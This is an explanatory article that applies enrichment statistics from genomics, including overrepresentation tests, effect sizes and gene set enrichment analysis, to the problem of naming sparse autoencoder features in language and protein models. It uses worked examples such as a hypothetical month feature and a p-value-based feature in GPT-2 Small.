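# Testing the meaning of sparse autoencoder features with enrichment statistics from genomics

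## Sparse autoencoder features, gene lists and the problem of naming them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary learned during training. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a feature. Some features respond to things a person can recognise at once, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. But training doesn't name the features, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each of several thousand or several million features stands for.

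Biologists have faced a similar problem for over twenty years. Their experiments produce long lists of genes, and a list of four hundred gene names means little even to a specialist. So they use a catalogue of gene functions to run enrichment tests, which check whether genes with a particular function appear on the list more often than expected by chance. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have begun to run these tests on sparse autoencoder features.

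### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called activations. Each position in that vector is a neuron, and most neurons stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, a hypothesis called superposition, is that the network represents more things than it has neurons, and that each thing corresponds to a combination of neurons.

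An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations. Write $x$ for the activations of one token at one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ a learned number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation, along with a constant vector $b$:

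$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the learned quantities so as to make a single loss small. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on activity, at a price $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, and it pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, closes a loophole: without it, training could lower the charge for free by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Many later SAEs drop the charge and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

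Templeton's group trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features may miss a good part of what goes on in the layer. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired (that is, never had an activation above zero) in a sample of ten million tokens, so there are no examples from which to name them.

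A feature has an activation on each input and a direction in the model's activation space. The encoder vector determines when the feature switches on, and the decoder direction determines what it then adds to the model's computation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that these need not match. In Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, they found that features in early layers line up with coherent groups of input tokens but hardly at all with groups of output tokens, and that the reverse is true in the last layers.

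### How features get their labels

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that there is no ground truth for checking a feature's label, so researchers have to infer one. They can collect the texts on which the feature is most active, or they can multiply the feature's direction by the model's output vocabulary and list the tokens it promotes most. For one feature in the survey, a strongly activating passage concerns starch, cooking pits and ovens, while the promoted tokens include "food", "Foods", "consumer" and "products". Both suggest food, but the tokens also suggest retail.

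People named most of the well-known features by reading examples. Templeton and colleagues displayed excerpts from the 20 texts that activated each feature most strongly, and for one feature these all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When there are millions of features, researchers use a language model instead. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that shows a model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and prompts it for a short description. The paper's estimated cost is about $200 per million features. A language model then uses only the description to sort texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Its picks are scored on precision (the share that activate the feature) and recall (the share of activating texts it picks).

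The label depends on which excerpts the labeller sees. When Paulo's group showed only the strongest examples, the descriptions were concise and accurate for those examples but didn't cover the feature's whole range. When they sampled evenly across activation levels, some descriptions became too broad to be informative. Another problem, which scoring only partly fixes, is that the labeller writes a free-text description after seeing the examples, and any forty excerpts will have something in common. In an enrichment test, the researcher instead fixes the list of candidate concepts before looking at the feature, then tests whether each concept is more common among the examples than expected by chance.

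### Gene lists and the Gene Ontology

That order of work requires a catalogue, and biology has one in the Gene Ontology. In the late 1990s the databases for fruit fly, mouse and yeast each described genes in its own vocabulary, which made it nearly impossible to compare organisms. *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, a history of the yeast database, recounts how their teams agreed to build the Gene Ontology as a shared vocabulary that none of them would own.

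The Gene Ontology consists of terms and the relations between them. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms in three categories: what a gene's product does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does so, and which larger biological process it serves. The terms run from general to specific. For example, "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is a subtype of "transcription regulator activity", and *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the descent from "metabolic process" to "4-nitrophenol metabolic process". An annotation records that a gene product has the function a term describes, and one gene usually needs several annotations. A gene annotated to a specific term also counts under the broader terms above it, so a gene annotated to the nuclear membrane also counts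 under the nucleus. The knowledgebase now holds over 1.1 million annotations with direct experimental support, from more than 185,000 publications.

The ontology makes naming a gene list a mechanical procedure. Suppose an experiment compares tumour cells with healthy ones and returns the genes whose activity differs. For each term, the biologist counts how many genes on the list are annotated with it and compares that count with the number expected from the term's frequency in the whole genome. The terms that appear clearly more often than expected become the summary of the list. Martin, Brun and colleagues (2004) published *GOToolBox*, software for finding over- and under-represented terms, when the ontology was only a few years old. Aleksander's group calls the ontology the standard tool for enrichment analysis.

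Applying the procedure to SAEs requires three terms. An item is the unit the test counts. A feature's top items are those that activate it most strongly, or those it most promotes in the model's output. A concept set contains all the items that a catalogue assigns to one concept.

| Genomics | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Gene | Item: a token, a text passage or a protein |
| Experiment | Feature |
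| Gene list from the experiment | The feature's top items |
| Gene Ontology term, with every gene annotated to it | Concept set, such as all past-tense verbs |
| Annotation of a gene to a term | Record that an item belongs to a concept set |

The left-hand column applies almost word for word to single-cell models, which take the gene activity of individual cells as input. A feature's top items are therefore genes themselves, and *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tests them directly against the Gene Ontology.

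Features resemble gene lists less closely in another respect. Biologists often treat a gene as simply on the list or off it, whereas a feature has a graded activation on every item, and what it responds to can change with the strength of activation. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones are also on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The name given to a feature might therefore depend on the activation cut-off used to make the list.

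The lack of a catalogue for language is a bigger obstacle. Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic feature because Arabic characters occupy fixed blocks in the Unicode standard, so a computer can decide what belongs to the concept. They concede that text about fantasy games would be much harder to define. Templeton's group, which studied more abstract features, found it hard to measure rigorously whether a concept is present in a text, and had another language model grade the examples. Nobody has catalogued the ideas in English prose the way the fly, mouse and yeast databases catalogued genes. Even the gene catalogue depends on how people define function. Pitarch and colleagues note that protein function, unlike protein sequence, has no single definition and shifts as laboratory methods change. The catalogue also has gaps and biases, which a later section discusses.

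### What a significant result means

An enrichment test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that a feature's top items have no connection with the concept, so that the concept appears among them only as often as expected by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that assumption, and every other assumption in the calculation, were correct. A small p-value therefore means that the data would be unusual under those assumptions. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize the other assumptions because a small p-value does not show which assumption failed. The null hypothesis may be false, or the calculation may have modeled chance incorrectly.

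The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and reports misreadings in every group. One common error was mistaking statistical significance for practical importance.

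An association's importance depends on its effect size, which is how strong the association is, not on how certain we are that it differs from zero. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* illustrates the difference with two simulated experiments that both have a p-value of 0.001, though the treatment raises the average by 2% in one and 35% in the other.

The gap can be far wider with features, because text is easy to obtain and samples are enormous. Suppose a concept covers 1% of all tokens, and a feature is active on 100,000 tokens, of which 1,200 belong to the concept. About 1,000 would be expected by chance. If tokens were independent draws, an excess that large would occur less than once in a hundred million tries. Yet 98.8% of the feature's active tokens lie outside the concept, so it would be absurd to name the feature after it.

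### Three claims behind one label

Someone who writes "this feature means Arabic script" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is association, meaning that the feature's activity coincides with Arabic script more than expected by chance. A stronger claim is selectivity, meaning that the feature fires on most Arabic script and on little else. The strongest is use, meaning that the model relies on the feature to identify Arabic script, so changing the feature changes what the model does with such text.

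Bricken and colleagues checked all three claims for their Arabic feature. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, a share about 620 times as large. An enrichment test directly addresses the claim that the two are associated, and here the association is beyond doubt.

Showing selectivity takes more work. The 81% figure is an average over all activation levels. It was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5, so a test confined to the top items would have missed the low values. In a random sample, the feature also failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired there instead. A feature that responded only to that prefix would pass an enrichment test for Arabic script with a very low p-value and near-perfect precision,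 while failing to fire on most Arabic text. An enrichment result therefore bears on selectivity only if the researcher reports precision and recall beside the p-value, and counts weak activations as well as strong ones.

Counting cannot establish whether a model uses a feature. An SAE learns from activations alone, and Bricken's group warned that its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text with no relevance to how the network functions. They tested this by ablation, setting the Arabic-script feature to zero and running the rest of the model, and its predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description. An enrichment test on its top input texts could easily find nothing, and the researcher would then set aside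 a feature with a clear effect.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a 2026 study of enrichment tests for sparse autoencoder features, treats enrichment as evidence of association and treats a causal role as a stronger claim.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does not explain the gap, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation. Ordinary prompts show how a model responds only to the variation in activity that those prompts produce. An intervention can change the activity in a direction that none of them explored. Two models could agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the intervention, so statistics computed from the prompts cannot in general determine the size of the response, or even its sign.

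One example, selected after the main analyses, uses Google's Gemma 2 model and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". It ranks 39 candidate features by a statistical score of how their activity relates to the model's answer. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

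## Counting the overlap between a feature's top items and a concept

The simplest enrichment test, the overrepresentation test, needs four numbers. The researcher chooses the number of a feature's top items to take, $n$. The reference set contains all $N$ items that could have appeared on that list. Of these, $K$ belong to the concept. The overlap, $k$, is the number of top items that belong to the concept.

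If the feature had no connection with the concept, its top items would be like $n$ items drawn at random from the $N$. Such a draw contains $nK/N$ concept items on average. The p-value is the probability that it contains $k$ or more:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{\min(K,n)} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $n$ items from the whole reference set. The numerator is the number of ways to pick exactly $x$ from the concept and the remaining $n-x$ from everything else. The resulting probabilities form the hypergeometric distribution, which differs from repeated coin tossing because no item can be picked twice. The sum is one-sided because only an excess of concept items counts as enrichment. This calculation is also called the one-sided Fisher's exact test, and it takes little computation. *paraORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)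 describes a program that tested 100 gene lists against 141,002 gene sets, about 14 million tests, in roughly nine seconds on a graphics card.

### Three months in a list of twenty

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and 40 of them are month names, counting different spellings and abbreviations. A researcher lists the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most and finds that three of them are month names.

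| | Month name | Other token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Not on the list | 37 | 49,943 | 49,980 |
| Total | 40 | 49,960 | 50,000 |

A random list of 20 would contain 0.016 months on average, and the probability of three or more is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Even a single month on the list would have a p-value of 0.016, below the usual limit of 0.05. The odds ratio compares the odds that a listed token is a month (3 to 17) with the odds for an unlisted one (37 to 49,943). With the four inner cells of the table named $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in reading order, it is

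$$\frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{3 \times 49{,}943}{17 \times 37} \approx 238$$

A different reference set would change these figures, and so would a correction for the number of concepts tried. Even if the result holds after both changes, it would be wrong to call this a month feature, because 17 of its 20 top tokens are not months and 37 of the 40 month tokens are missing from the list. The three months might be April, May and June, and the other 17 tokens might be names like Alice, Rose and Grace. The feature would then promote women's first names, including three that are also months.

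The p-value is correct, but it compares the list only with random draws, which are a very weak baseline. It doesn't test whether another concept would fit the list better, or measure how much of the list the months account for.

### Where to cut the list

The p-value depends on how many top items the researcher chooses to count. Suppose the three months are the top three tokens and no other month is in the top 100. Cutting the list after three tokens gives a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. Cutting it after 20 gives $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and after 100 about $7 \times 10^{-5}$. A researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports only the best one will overstate the evidence.

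The common solution is to fix the length of the list in advance. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* takes the 20 genes with the highest mean activation for every feature in two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, and runs a one-sided Fisher test on each list. For many features, 20 is the wrong length. If a feature responds to a single gene, the other 19 are irrelevant, and if it responds to 300, the list holds only a fifteenth of them. A fixed length also limits how much of a concept the list can contain. Even the list for a perfect month feature could include at most 20 of the 40 month tokens.

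*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a blog post about another single-cell model, lets the cut-off vary from feature to feature. It uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many genes a feature's activation is effectively spread over:

$$\mathrm{PR}_i = \frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ on gene $j$. If a feature has the same activation on $m$ genes and none on the rest, the formula gives $m$. When activations are uneven, the strongest ones largely determine the result. A feature with an activation of 10 on one gene and 1 on a hundred others has a participation ratio of about 4, so the list would include the strongly activated gene and three of the others. Across the 5,120 features of the AIDO.Cell autoencoder, the median was about 25 genes, close to the conventional 20, but the values ranged from one gene to thousands.

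The adaptive cut-off fits the length of the list to each feature, but this makes the test's sensitivity vary between features. With a list of one gene, the smallest possible p-value is $K/N$, which is 0.005 for a set of 100 genes out of 20,000, however strongly the feature responds to its gene. With a list of several thousand genes, an overlap only slightly above chance can be significant.

### What on-or-off counting discards

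Once the researcher has cut the list, the test doesn't use the order of the items on either side of the cut, or how strongly the feature activates on them. The result is the same whether the three months are in places 1 to 3 or 18 to 20, and the token in place 21 counts the same as the one in place 50,000.

The loss can be larger when the items are long. Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, study stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. They count a feature as firing in a sequence if it is active on any amino acid, so one faint activation counts as much as strong activation from end to end. Longer sequences also offer more chances to fire, so comparing long sequences with short ones would produce enrichment from length alone. In their analyses of location in the cell, the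 group chose comparison sequences of matching length.

Researchers can keep some of this information by testing activation strengths directly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) compares 1,000 texts that contain reasoning with 1,000 that don't, using each feature's highest activation in each text. A feature becomes a candidate only if it meets three conditions. It must have a corrected p-value of at most 0.01 on the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the activations in the two groups. The other two conditions are modest thresholds that exclude features with a statistically significant but very small difference between the groups. Cohen's d must be at least 0.3, meaning that the group averages differ by at least 0.3 standard deviations. The area under the curve must be at least 0.6, meaning that a randomly chosen reasoning text has a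 higher activation than a randomly chosen non-reasoning text at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A test can also combine counting with activation strength. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looks for features that respond to one word. It measures the share of a feature's top 20 places that the word and its case variants occupy, and the relative gap between the two highest activations, $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$. The share alone would not distinguish a feature with one very large activation from a feature with 20 nearly equal ones. Only 1.48% of the features in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, met both these criteria and a third.

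### Why large samples make almost everything significant

With enough data, even a negligible association becomes significant, as in the earlier case of a concept that made up 1% of all tokens and 1.2% of those on which a feature was active. The role of sample size follows from a simple formula. Suppose a concept covers a share $p$ of all positions, and it is $r$ times as common where the feature fires. If the feature fires at $n$ positions, a small part of the whole, the excess measured in standard deviations is approximately

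$$Z \approx (r-1)\sqrt{\frac{np}{1-p}}$$

$Z$ grows with the square root of $n$ even if the strength of the association, $r$, stays the same. In the earlier case, $p$ is 0.01 and $r$ is 1.2, so $Z$ is 6.4 with 100,000 active tokens. With 1,000 active tokens, $Z$ would be 0.64, which is indistinguishable from noise.

Something like this may explain a result in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. At layer 7 of scGPT, 2,028 of the 2,048 features (99%) were significantly enriched for at least one of 56 cell types, based on activations at about 3.56 million gene positions in 3,000 cells. The patterns make biological sense. For example, kidney features were more active in kidney cells. But because nearly every feature passes the test, it can't distinguish features that identify a cell type from those that are only slightly more active in one.

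The usual remedy is to require a minimum effect size as well as significance, but this also discards weak associations that are real. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows the same problem in simulated physics experiments, where software infers an unseen product from an imbalance between measured inputs and outputs. A rule based on significance alone raised false alarms when the measured output was only 2.5% or 5% out of calibration. Also requiring an imbalance above 6% stopped the false alarms, but the stricter rule missed real hidden products that carried 2.5% or 5% of the total, even though the imbalances were 16 and 31 standard errors from zero.

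### Five measures of how strong the overlap is

Researchers use several effect sizes, and the month example shows how far apart they can be.

| Measure | Calculation | Month example |
|---|---|---|
| Fold enrichment | $(k/n)\,/\,(K/N)$ | 187.5 |
| Log odds ratio (base 2) | $\log_2(ad/bc)$ | 7.9 |
| Precision | $k/n$ | 0.15 |
| Recall | $k/K$ | 0.075 |
| F1 | $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}\,/\,(\text{precision} + \text{recall})$ | 0.10 |

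Fold enrichment and the odds ratio compare the overlap with chance, and both are very large here because months are so rare in the vocabulary. The relevant measures for choosing a label are precision, recall and F1, which compare the overlap with a perfect match and are all poor.

Another drawback of fold enrichment is that its maximum depends on how common the concept is. Precision can't exceed 1, so fold enrichment can't exceed $N/K$, which is 1,250 for the months but only 2 for a concept that covers half of all items. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* accepts features with a fold enrichment above 4, a threshold that even a perfect match can't exceed if the concept covers a quarter or more of the text.

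The odds ratio has no upper limit, but it becomes infinite whenever $b$ or $c$ is zero and the other cells are not. A list of 20 tokens that are all months and a list of one token that happens to be a month therefore both have infinite odds ratios, and the program by Wu and colleagues reports them as such. Liu and colleagues instead add 0.5 to each of the four cells before dividing. That would give the one-token list an odds ratio of about 3,800 and the 20-token list about 100,000, so the longer list would at least rank higher.

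Precision depends on how common the concept is in the data. The same month feature would have higher precision on diaries than on computer code, because diaries mention months more often. Two precision figures are therefore comparable only if the concept is about equally common in both samples.

### Rare tokens and small counts

Ratios of frequencies are especially misleading for rare tokens. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the score for a feature and a token was the token's frequency where the feature fires, divided by its frequency overall. Suppose a token occurs $m$ times in $N$ positions, and the feature fires on all $m$ occurrences and $F$ times in total. The score is then

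$$\frac{m/F}{m/N} = \frac{N}{F}$$

If a feature fires on every occurrence of a token, its fold enrichment does not depend on how often the token occurs. In a text of 100,000 positions, a feature that fires 200 times scores 500 if it fires on all 100 occurrences of a common token, which make up half of its firings. It also scores 500 if it fires on all three occurrences of a rare token, which make up only 1.5% of its firings.

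This happened with the twelve features that first came out as the most selective, whose top tokens occurred between 3 and 29 times in the test text. Considering only tokens with at least 60 occurrences solved the problem, but it also rules out any genuine feature for a rarer token. Ranking features by how often they fire was no better, because it favoured features that are nearly always on, and their top token was always "the".

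Small counts can also make a good label look bad, so precision needs to be reported with the count it is based on. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks descriptions of features in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. Each description names a class of amino acid and the structural or functional context in which the feature fires, and the study reports precision, recall and fold enrichment for both parts. Five descriptions failed on context, but two of these were tested on only four and seven firing positions, too few to refute them.

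### Precision, recall and F1 as conditions for a label

Since significance is too weak a condition, many studies of features set a minimum for precision or F1 instead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a rule similar to a precision minimum: a feature counts as representing a semantic concept only if that concept is the best explanation for at least six of ten strongly activating passages, and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, would explain them on its own. The month feature, with 15% of its list explained, would fail. This kind of rule doesn't require any minimum recall, so a feature that covers only a small part of a concept can pass and be labeled with the whole concept.

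F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) use it to compare features of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed proteins. They scale each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, then count the feature as on or off at thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. For each pair of feature and concept, they keep the threshold with the highest F1. They count a pair as a match if its F1 exceeds 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set of the same size. The second set matters because the best of five thresholds will score well partly by luck.

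Simon and Zou ran into a problem with recall. One feature fired on two particular positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. It never fired outside them in the test set, so its precision was perfect. But the annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall was 0.011 and its F1 was about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore redefined recall as the share of regions in which the feature fires at least once, which raised both recall and F1 to 1.0.

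The change is reasonable because the feature identifies the enzyme family without error. *RumiFold* (2026) describes the same pattern in another protein model, where most labelled features detect a family or domain by firing on a few amino acids of each member. Still, the adjusted score supports a narrower label than it seems to. The feature marks the presence of a recombinase region, but its activity doesn't show where the region begins and ends, and the name "tyrosine recombinase domain" leaves out the two positions the feature responds to.

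An F1 limit of 0.5 is also fairly lenient. A feature with perfect recall reaches it with a precision of only one third, which means it can fire twice as often outside a concept as inside. Simon and Zou describe three features that matched TonB-dependent receptors, a group of barrel-shaped bacterial proteins. One had an F1 of 0.998 and was specific to these receptors. The other two, with 0.793 and 0.611, also fired on other barrel-shaped proteins. All three pass the limit, but "barrel" would be a better name for the last two.

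Annotation errors also affect these scores. Precision counts unannotated items as lacking the concept, which is often false. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise helices, a common protein shape, from Boltz-1's activations. The classifiers' F1 was 0.85 against labels computed for every amino acid, but 0.41 against Swiss-Prot's sparse experimental labels. The computed labels identified 90% of the apparent false positives under the Swiss-Prot labels as helices. A low F1 can therefore understate how well a feature matches its concept, whereas a high fold enrichment doesn't guarantee a good match.

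### A filter with three limits

Liu and colleagues combine several of these conditions. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a model of disordered protein regions, and wanted to know which features go with a given function. In one comparison they set 101 sequences from proteins of the nuclear pore, the gateway into the cell nucleus, against 100,000 randomly chosen disordered regions. For each feature, $n$ is the number of nuclear pore sequences, $N$ the total in both sets, $K$ the number of sequences in which the feature fires, and $k$ the number of those that come from the nuclear pore. They convert the overlap into a standard score, using the mean and variance of the hypergeometric distribution:

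$$Z = \frac{k - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{nK}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{nK(N-K)(N-n)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

A feature must meet three criteria. Its false discovery rate, computed from $Z$, must be at most $10^{-3}$. Its log odds ratio must exceed 1, meaning the odds of firing are more than twice as high in the labelled sequences. It must fire in at least 5% of those sequences. The group also removes features that mostly peak within two amino acids of a region's edge, since those probably respond to the point where the region was cut out of its protein.

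The 5% minimum firing rate also removes features whose $Z$ scores are badly wrong. For example, it removes a feature that fires in two of the 101 nuclear pore sequences and in none of the others. That feature has a log odds ratio of about 12 and a $Z$ of 44.5, which corresponds to a p-value below $10^{-400}$, but the exact hypergeometric probability is about $10^{-6}$. The $Z$ score relies on a normal approximation, which is very poor when the expected count is 0.002.

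None of the three limits concerns precision. For example, a feature would pass all three if it fired in 66 of the 664 sequences labelled for stress granules (clumps of protein and RNA that form in stressed cells) and in 5,000 of the 100,000 comparison sequences. Its log odds ratio would be 1.07 and its $Z$ would be 5.8, but almost 99% of the sequences in which it fired would come from the comparison set. The month feature would also pass the second and third limits, with a log odds ratio of 7.9 and a recall of 7.5%.

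The filter suits Liu and colleagues' purpose. They ranked the surviving features by log odds ratio and kept the top 30, so weak features were unlikely to be included. They then trained the model to generate sequences that activate those features, which doesn't require naming them. To interpret the leading features, they separately examined the amino acids around each feature's strongest activations. For the nuclear pore, these included repeats of phenylalanine and glycine, which biologists already knew from its proteins.

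## Using the whole ranking: gene set enrichment and token set enrichment

An overlap test requires a cut-off and ignores all differences among the items below it. This matters most when all members of a concept set change only slightly. Biologists found such a case in a 2003 study of muscle from 43 men with and without type 2 diabetes. None of the more than 22,000 genes differed significantly between the groups after correction for the number of tests. But 94 of 106 genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the process that supplies cells with most of their energy, were less active in the diabetic men. Their activity was typically only about 20% lower, so few of them would have made a list of the most changed genes.

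The study introduced gene set enrichment analysis, a test that uses the rank order of all the genes and needs no cut-off. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) revised it into the current standard version in *Gene set enrichment analysis*.

### The running sum

The method ranks all $N$ items by a score $r_j$, highest first. In genomics, the score might be the correlation between a gene's activity and which of two groups a patient belongs to. Going down the list, a running total starts at zero, rises at each member of the concept set and falls at every other item. The total climbs early if the members are concentrated at the top, while the rises and falls roughly cancel if the members are scattered. The enrichment score is the total's largest deviation from zero, in either direction.

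For a concept set $S$ with $K$ members, the total after $i$ items is $P_{\text{hit}}(i) - P_{\text{miss}}(i)$, where

$$P_{\text{hit}}(i) = \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \in S}} \frac{|r_j|^{\alpha}}{\sum_{m \in S} |r_m|^{\alpha}}, \qquad P_{\text{miss}}(i) = \sum_{\substack{j \le i \\ j \notin S}} \frac{1}{N-K}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the scores matter. With $\alpha = 0$, every member adds $1/K$, and the result is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, an older measure of the difference between two distributions. With $\alpha = 1$, the usual choice, each member adds an amount proportional to its score. The additions for members and the subtractions for non-members each sum to 1 over the whole list, so the running total always ends at zero.

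Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, four of which are months, and the score measures how strongly a feature promotes each token. If "April" has a score of 4 and the absolute values of the four months' scores add up to 10, then with $\alpha = 1$ "April" adds 4/10 to the running sum. Each of the six other tokens subtracts 1/6.

| Place | Token | Score | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
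| 1 | April (month) | 4.0 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | June (month) | 3.0 | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Alice | 2.5 | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | May (month) | 2.0 | +0.20 | **0.73** |
| 5 | Rose | 1.0 | −0.17 | 0.57 |
| 6 | the | 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.40 |
| 7 | of | −0.5 | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| 8 | March (month) | −1.0 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| 9 | blue | −2.0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | seven | −3.0 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

The total peaks at "May" with a value of 0.73, which is the enrichment score. With equal steps, the score would be 0.58, also at "May". The set members at or before the peak form the leading-edge subset, which contains April, June and May but not March. The score therefore comes from the three months that are also women's first names, as in the earlier example.

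Subramanian and colleagues used leading edges similarly on cancer cells with a mutated p53 gene. One set of signalling genes was significantly enriched, and two others narrowly missed the threshold. The three leading edges had 16, 11 and 13 genes, and four genes appeared in all three. Those four belong to one smaller pathway, so the three results probably reflect a single change in the cells.

### From a score to a p-value

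To judge a score of 0.73, we need to know what scores would arise by chance. The simplest way is to keep the ranking and draw four tokens at random to stand in for the months. Of the 210 possible draws, 25 give a score of at least 0.73, so the p-value is 0.12. Even if the months took the top four places, the p-value would be 1/210, or about 0.005.

Genomics researchers can instead shuffle the sample labels. Subramanian and colleagues randomly reassign samples to groups, rank the genes again and recompute the score, repeating this 1,000 times. Among the shuffled scores with the same sign as the real one, the p-value is the share that are at least as extreme. Shuffling samples preserves the correlations between genes, which shuffling genes would destroy. A feature's direction has no samples to shuffle, so researchers need another model of chance, which a later section discusses.

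Testing a whole catalogue of sets takes two more steps. Small sets reach high scores by chance more easily than large ones, so the method first divides each set's score by that set's average score under shuffled labels. It then estimates the false discovery rate by comparing these normalised scores with those from the shuffles.

For the diabetes data, the revised method gave the oxidative phosphorylation genes a p-value of 0.008 and a false discovery rate of 0.04. An overlap test on the same data gave 0.08 and 0.50, so it would have missed them. Subramanian and colleagues cite other studies that support the biological finding, but *Gene Expression in Skeletal Muscle Biopsies from People with Type 2 Diabetes*, from 2009, reports no significant change in these genes as a group, either in patients or in their close relatives. That study used arrays that measured about twice as many transcripts,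 which may account for part of the disagreement.

Comparing whole rankings can also reveal agreement that is missed when comparing short lists. In two lung cancer studies, one from Boston and one from Michigan, the lists of the 100 genes most strongly associated with a poor outcome had only 12 genes in common. Subramanian's group treated the Boston list as a gene set and tested it against the full Michigan ranking. It was strongly enriched, with a p-value below 0.001, and so was the Michigan list in the Boston ranking.

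The 2003 version of the method used equal steps, which caused false positives. A set could get a high score because its genes were clustered together, even if they were in the middle of the ranking, where genes barely differ between the groups. In a comparison of male and female cells, Subramanian and colleagues report that one such set had a p-value of 0.023 with equal steps and 0.54 with weighted steps. For genes that escape X-chromosome inactivation, a set with a known connection to sex, the p-value fell from 0.007 to below 0.001.

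### Token set enrichment in GPT-2 small

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, an informal blog post, adapted the method to language models under the name token set enrichment analysis. They studied features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. For each feature they ranked the whole vocabulary by

$$s_t = u_t \cdot d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $u_t$ is the vector GPT-2 uses in its last step to compute token $t$'s logit, the number that determines the token's probability. The score $s_t$, which they call a logit weight, therefore estimates how much the feature would raise or lower that logit if its direction went straight to the output. It leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature.

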